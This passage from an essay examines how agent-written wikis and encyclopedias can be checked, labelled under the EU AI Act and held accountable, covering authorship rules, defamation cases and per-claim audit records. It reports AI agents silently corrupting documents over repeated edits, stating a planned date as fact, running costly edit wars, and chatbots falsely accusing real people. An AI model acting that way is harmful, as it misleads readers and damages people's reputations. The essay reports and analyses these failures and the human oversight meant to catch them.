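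Semnani and colleagues studied an encyclopedia written by people, and no comparable rate exists for an agent-written one. An agent's pages could contradict each other less often, because it can read every related page before writing, or more often, because it can produce a thousand pages before anyone notices that two of them disagree.

Comparing every pair of pages soon takes a lot of computation. A wiki with n pages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one the size of Newton's has more than a million. In June 2026, a reader named hmbseaotter described a scheme that needs fewer comparisons, posted below Karpathy's text. When a source arrives, the agent compares its claims only with the pages it affects and grades any contradiction by severity. A serious contradiction stops the update until the owner resolves it and writes down why. A simple script searches the files for unresolved cases, so the agent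 can't skip this step. Later cleaning covers only the pages that have changed and those linked to them. If 15 pages have changed and each is linked to 20 others, the agent makes about 300 comparisons.

The scheme has two gaps. The script can stop only contradictions that the agent noticed and labelled. Two old pages that conflict but share no link may also never be compared, so hmbseaotter still runs a full check after adding many sources.

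### When a page becomes a source

Karpathy recommends saving good answers as new pages so that the work isn't lost. *Knowledge Compounding* treats writing search results back into the wiki as essential. But a later agent may mistake a saved answer for evidence. Suppose a wiki's owner asks which of two bridges cost more, and the agent guesses an exchange rate to compare them, then saves the answer as a page. Six months later, another agent cites that page for one bridge's cost in dollars, even though the figure depends on the guessed rate.

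*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes an agent system for businesses that addresses this problem by giving wiki pages a lower status than sources. The system uses the pages as background when it answers a question, because they are short and easy to read. But condensing documents into pages loses information, so only the original sources and the claims tied directly to them count as evidence. Each generated page carries a notice explaining this.

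An agent-written wiki can be kept current only if every claim can be traced to its source. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki of 5,825 pages in which each page lists its sources and when it was created and last updated, and a person or agent can follow a reference to the original paragraph. An operator could set a stricter rule by having software reject any citation to another page of the same wiki, which most encyclopedias would want.

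### How errors build up

Every update gives an agent another chance to damage correct text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measures this by simulating long editing jobs in 52 fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 rounds of editing, three of the strongest models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The other 16 models tested did worse. Giving the models tools didn't help, and the damage was greater with longer documents, more rounds of editing, and irrelevant files.

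At a steady rate, losing 25% in 20 rounds would mean losing about 1.4% per round, since 0.986^20 ≈ 0.75. A page that an agent revised once a month would then have about 16% of its content damaged after a year. The actual damage came from a few severe errors, so many revisions would do no harm and an occasional one would do a lot. The documents also included specialised formats that are easier to break than an encyclopedia article. The figure can't be used to forecast damage to any wiki, but it is a reason to inspect what each revision changed.

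Condensing pages carries a risk of its own. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's stored knowledge can drift from the truth when the agent summarises its own summaries. "Some engineers suspected cracks in the deck" might become "engineers suspected cracks" and then "the deck had cracks". The paper proposes measuring the drift after T updates as

drift = distance between E(current memory) and E(trusted record)

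where E is a text's meaning as a list of numbers, as in the comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. This could alert an operator to a page that has wandered far from its sources. Like the word-overlap scores described earlier, it would probably miss a changed date.

People and agents avoid most of the mistakes that accumulate over repeated edits if they condense or update a page from its original sources rather than from the previous version. Karpathy's rule that the agent must never alter the sources makes such a rebuild possible. But a rebuild takes more work than a small edit and may introduce new mistakes. It is usually better to change only the affected claims, and to rebuild pages that have become unreliable.

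No published study seems to have followed an agent-written wiki for months while people counted its errors. The closest evidence is the simulation above and accounts by owners such as Newton, whose wiki was about a month old. An operator could begin such a study by having people check 300 random claims and recheck them six months later. For each new error, they would record whether the claim had become outdated or an agent had introduced the mistake. They would also need to count correct claims that had disappeared.

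### Documentation that agents generate from code

Agents also write wikis that explain how software works. DeepWiki, Google's Code Wiki and LangChain's *OpenWiki* do this automatically. LangChain says that OpenWiki links the facts on a page to the evidence in the code, so that updates can focus on what changed, and that it can run updates on a schedule.

Wikis about code are easier to keep current. Version control records every change, so an agent can see exactly which files have changed since it last wrote a page. The agent can also check the page against the code. To test a claim that a program retries a failed download three times, for example, it can make a download fail and count the attempts. A simple script can find references to functions that no longer exist.

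Other claims in the documentation can't be tested this way. The code shows that the program tries three times, but not why its developers chose three or whether they regard it as a mistake. An agent explaining the choice has to find a record of the reason or guess.

Live systems can play the same role as code. Another reader of Karpathy's text, distorx, describes a wiki of about 7,500 notes on a set of servers. Scripts query the machines on timers and rewrite the notes as the equipment changes. The owner reports that the wiki stays up to date without attention, but gives no count of errors. This method suits facts that scripts can retrieve from the machines they describe, which excludes subjects such as treaties or dead composers.

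### An encyclopedia that agents edit together

The proposal for an encyclopedia run entirely by agents, mentioned at the start, would take automatic upkeep furthest, with articles that change whenever a major journal or newspaper publishes something relevant. The economic argument is that many people ask the same questions, so a powerful model could answer once for everyone, instead of weaker models answering each person separately.

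The saving depends on how often a page changes compared with how often people read it. If each new article affects 10 to 15 pages, as in Karpathy's wiki, 1,000 articles would cause 10,000 to 15,000 revisions a day. Frequent revisions may be worth paying for on a page about a common disease. For a page that three people read each year, it would be cheaper to wait until someone asks before updating it.

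The author also worried that agents might coordinate badly in a shared wiki and run up large bills in pointless edit wars. Karpathy counts it as an advantage that agents don't get bored, but it also means that two agents that trust different sources for a bridge's opening year could keep restoring their own versions long after people would have tired of the dispute. The author thought these problems could be solved but didn't say how. One fairly simple solution would be for software to lock the sentence after the second reversal and send both sources to a person.

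## Who answers for errors

If an encyclopedia written by agents falsely states that a living person once went to prison, somebody has to find out whether the error came from the source, the draft, the check or a later edit. Somebody must also have a duty to correct the page. And somebody bears the consequences, which include the damage to the person's reputation and the hours spent on repair.

An agent can do much of the work of tracing an error, such as comparing old versions of the page, reopening the source and searching thousands of other pages for the same mistake. It can also correct the error, but nobody can hold it responsible for doing so, because its operator can switch it off or replace its model at any time. A court can, however, order a company to change a page and fine it for refusing. When decisions on Grokipedia's suggested edits stopped for five months, only xAI, the company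 that runs it, could have restarted them.

An agent can't bear the consequences of an error, since it has no money to pay damages and no licence or job to lose. Unless a person or company compensates them, readers and anyone the page describes wrongly are left with the harm. The agent TomWikiAssist promised to take responsibility for its content, but volunteers had to deal with its articles.

### Why an AI tool can't be an author

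Scientific journals had to settle this question soon after ChatGPT appeared. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. Accountability here means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy.

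A language model can draft a paper and write "I approve", but it fails the last condition. The committee bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality. One author also has to be available after publication to answer critics and supply data. A model in a new session has no memory of the paper, and the company that runs it may have retired it by then.

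The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) adds the legal argument that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because it is not a legal entity. This argument is weaker on its own, because legislatures can create legal entities that aren't human. A company, for example, can sign contracts and defend itself in court. But even if a law gave an agent the same status, the agent would need assets before anyone it had harmed could collect damages.

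Someone who designs a study and critically reviews a model's draft can meet all four conditions without writing every sentence, as long as they disclose how they used the model. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. It also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source, so a medical author who finds a fact in an agent-built encyclopedia has to open and cite the underlying paper.

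### Responsibility in evidence synthesis

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, October 2025) sets out a similar position for systematic reviews, shared by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI.

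Authors must disclose any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as deciding whether a study qualifies, extracting its results or drafting a summary of how strong the evidence is. They generally needn't list a tool that only corrected spelling or grammar. For each disclosed use, they should report:

- the tool, its version and the date
- its purpose and the parts of the review it affected
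- the evidence that it was suitable for the job
- any steps they took to verify its output
- any interest they have in the tool
- its limitations and possible biases

Before using AI, authors should consider who the review is for, how much error its conclusions can tolerate and how they could reduce the risk. AI may improve some reviews. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that an AI tool could reduce this risk as a second screener.

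Holding authors accountable for a tool assumes they can judge it. Often the only tests available are the developer's own, as with otto-SR. The policy therefore calls on developers to publish their evaluations and limitations, and advises authors to look for independent tests and run a pilot if they are unsure. Finding tests and running pilots takes time that a small team may not have. The four organisations can refuse to publish a review that breaks the rules, but they have no such power over a tool's developer.

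### Waites's contribution statement

Waites puts the contribution statement of *Artificial Organisations* at the front of the paper so that readers know before they start that the Perseverance Composition Engine composed it. The statement credits Waites with designing the engine, developing the theory and directing about 500 composition projects, in which he instructed the agents, checked their output, corrected errors and settled disputes between them. He also did "very light editing of the final draft". Another contributor, identified as PJ, ran the literature search that led to the impossible assignment, but the byline names only Waites.

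This fits the journal editors' rules fairly well, since critical review counts toward authorship and the engine isn't listed as an author. The statement gives the same reason as the editors for not listing it, that only people can be accountable for a paper's correctness and attributions.

The paper's introduction mistakenly refers to "474 completed projects". By the paper's own count, 327 of 474 projects were completed, which matches the 69% completion rate the introduction gives next. A reader who notices the error knows to write to Waites, because he accepts responsibility for the text. But the reader can't tell from the statement how the error got there. The Composer may have written the phrase and the Corroborator passed it, or it may have been added in a late revision. The reader also can't tell whether Waites checked that sentence, because the statement describes his work on the paper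 as a whole.

### When EU law requires a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an operator that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated the text. The Act calls the operator a "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also applies to operators outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU.

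The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms. The Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems but, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, left Article 50 largely untouched. The one delay gives makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the required hidden, machine-readable marks to their output.

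In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets the article. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. A chatbot's answer to one user doesn't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that could be publicly debated.

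The Commission's examples do not include an encyclopedia. An article on a vaccine or a serving politician seems clearly covered, while one on the metre of a medieval poem may not be. An operator with thousands of pages would find it simpler to label all of them than to sort them. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but text published later does, even if an agent wrote it before that date. A wiki that agents revise every week will probably lose this exemption as its pages change.

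Readers must be able to see the label when they first encounter the text, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) suggests an icon with the letters "AI" near the headline. Grokipedia's "fact-checked by Grok" label may not be enough, because it names the model but doesn't identify it as the article's writer.

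### The exception for human review

An operator doesn't need the label if a text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must hold. The Commission's guidelines set a fairly high standard for the first:

| What happened before publication | Does it count as human review or editorial control? |
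|---|---|
| Someone who knows the subject examined the substance and checked the facts | Yes |
| An editor with the power to change or reject the text judged its substance, including its facts and sources | Yes |
| Another AI system reviewed the text and a person corrected the grammar | No |
| An editor approved the text without engaging with its substance | No |
| The publisher had an editorial policy but nobody applied it to this text | No |
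| A person reviewed the text, and an AI system then changed its substance | No longer |

The last row matters most for a wiki that agents keep up to date. If a doctor spent five hours on an article about a medicine and an agent rewrote the paragraph on side effects the next day, the exception would lapse unless someone reviewed the new paragraph. Waites's engine wouldn't meet the standard without a human reviewer, however strict its Corroborator is.

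Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The responsible party can be a person or an organisation, such as a company, so the law doesn't require the employee who read the draft to take on that responsibility. The operator must make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

Companies that sign the code and aren't already subject to media standards must have a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. But the code expressly doesn't require them to document each review. This makes the ban on cursory approval hard to enforce, because an authority might find no evidence of whether an editor had checked a particular article. The authority could still compare the number of reviewers with the number of pages. One reviewer couldn't check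 the facts in 1,000 long articles a week, for example, because that would take about 5,000 hours.

Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €6,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the article differently.

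Labelling a text doesn't excuse false statements in it. The code describes the label as information about the text's origin, not its trustworthiness, and the ordinary laws on reputation and personal data still apply.

### False statements about real people in court

Most of the lawsuits so far concern chatbots and search engines. A few are closer to what an encyclopedia would face, because the company had published the disputed statement where anyone could read it.

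| Case | Alleged false statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host faced a claim of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft*, Maryland | Bing merged an aerospace educator with a man convicted of a terrorism-related crime | Sent to private arbitration, October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | Meta's AI linked an activist to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled, August 2025 |
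| Wolf River Electric against Google, Minnesota | An AI summary in search results said the state was suing a solar company | No judgment by the end of 2025 |
| Campact against xAI, Hamburg | Grok's account on X said that taxpayers' money funded a campaign group | Preliminary injunction against xAI, September 2025 |
| A company against a business information site, Kiel | The site said the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets | Judgment against the site, February 2024 |

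OpenAI won the Georgia case for three separate reasons. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he could check the real court document. Mark Walters, the radio host, hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also couldn't recover damages, since the journalist didn't believe the claim and never published it.

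An encyclopedia's owner would have trouble using the first and third of these arguments. People consult encyclopedias for facts, often without the source in front of them, and a public page may have thousands of readers. A prominent disclaimer like Hargadon's might help, but the Georgia ruling depended on what one sceptical journalist knew, so it doesn't establish that a disclaimer is enough.

The German cases are closer to the situation of an agent-built reference work. In Hamburg, the court treated the statement on Grok's public account as xAI's own. The Kiel site used software to collect notices from public registers, with no language model writing the text, and matched a notice to the wrong company. The court held the operator directly responsible, even though no employee had made the decision. An encyclopedia that publishes without human review is more like that site than like a private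 chat. However, the rulings were a preliminary order and a lower court's judgment, and they don't bind courts elsewhere.

Fault is a harder question in the United States. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted its truth, and a private person usually has to show at least negligence. If no employee read the page, a court has to decide what the company should have done. A complaint from the person concerned makes fault easier to prove, because the company has had a warning. No court in the table's cases decided whether a complaint counts as a warning if only a model reads it.

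American law also protects websites from liability for information that someone else provided. Wikipedia can use this defence, since volunteers write its articles. It's unclear whether the defence would cover an encyclopedia written by its owner's model. The owner might have a better argument if the model had only copied a sentence from another site.

European data protection law also lets people demand the correction of inaccurate personal data without proving fault. In March 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering his children. A regulator's order to correct a page would help such a person, but they would normally have to sue for compensation.

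### A record for each claim

A responsible editor can investigate a complaint only if the project has kept the evidence. For each claim, the project should keep at least the source passage, the model and version that wrote the claim, the checks, the name of the person who approved it and any later corrections. This record overlaps with what Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to report for a whole review, but it lets an editor look up a single sentence.

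Suppose an article on the invented Marrow Bridge gives the wrong date for its reopening. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The bridge reopened in March 1981" (page version 3) |
| Source passage | Local newspaper, 9 January 1981: "The council expects the bridge to reopen in March" |
| Drafted by | Model A, version 2.1, with the instructions of 2 May 2026 |
| Checked by | Model B, version 5, on 3 May 2026: supported |
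| Approved by | R. Hale, on 4 May 2026: read version 3, did not open the source |
| Corrections | None |

In September a reader sends a photograph of the reopening ceremony, dated October 1982. Hale opens the record and sees that the newspaper had reported only a plan to reopen. The drafting agent had stated the plan as fact, the checking agent had missed the error, and Hale had never seen the passage. He finds the newspaper's report of the ceremony, changes the date and adds an entry with the old wording, the new source and the reason for the change.

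The same fault may have affected other pages. An agent can search the records for claims that were written under the same instructions and have source passages containing words such as "expects", "planned" or "due to". If it finds 80 claims and each takes two minutes to check, Hale can review them all in under three hours. Without the stored passages, someone would have to reopen the sources for every page.

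The repair depended on what the newspaper passage said. If the newspaper had reported that the bridge reopened in March 1981, the source would have been wrong, and Hale would have needed to check other claims that cite it. If the passage had given October 1982, he would have compared page versions to find the edit that changed the date.

The record has to store these details when the claim is written or changed. Asking the agent months later why it chose March 1981 would only produce a plausible guess, and Hale couldn't repeat the draft or the check if the developer had withdrawn the model. New entries should not replace old ones, because a log that software can relabel, as happened on Grokipedia, is poor evidence of past decisions.

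Each approval must refer to a particular version of the page. Otherwise Hale's name could stay on an article after an agent had replaced half its sentences, and the EU exception might no longer apply. The entry should also describe what he did, because reading a page for ten minutes is very different from checking every source.

### A signature without time to check

Naming a reviewer may only give the operator someone to blame. If Hale has to approve 100 articles in a 40-hour week, each with 150 claims, he has less than ten seconds for each of the 15,000 claims. At two minutes per claim, he could check 1,200, or 8%. The operator who set the quota has more influence over the error rate than Hale does.

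In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to a failure in an automated system can be blamed for it, even if they had little control over what happened. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

A named signer can also fail to check despite having enough time. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer signed a court filing that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. It cited nonexistent court decisions, and the lawyer who signed it hadn't read any of the decisions cited. In June 2023 the judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. American lawyers were already personally responsible for what they signed, and courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Those cases don't show how many lawyers check more carefully because they have to sign, since a filing without invented citations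 attracts no attention.

Experiments give some support to the idea of named responsibility. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. But in an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), imposing accountability from outside made no measurable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

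Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) may help explain the mixed results. They found that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion. It also helps if they expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. A reviewer who knows that an auditor will recheck ten of this week's claims comes closer to meeting these conditions than one who clicks "approve" and never hears back.

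None of these studies tested people reviewing encyclopedia drafts or showed that accountability can make up for missing time. A direct test would give reviewers articles with planted errors. Half the reviewers would sign their names and expect an audit, and the other half would stay anonymous. Within each group, some would have ten minutes per article and others five hours. If signing helped reviewers find more errors only when they had five hours, that would support the objection. If it also helped those with ten minutes, named responsibility would be worth having even in a project that can't check every article fully.

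Until someone runs such a test, an operator can at least avoid asking people to sign for work they had no time to do. Hale's approval could read "checked 12 of 150 claims against their sources", with his name on only those 12. The company that chose to publish the other 138 would answer for them, and it could reduce his quota if it wanted him to check more claims.
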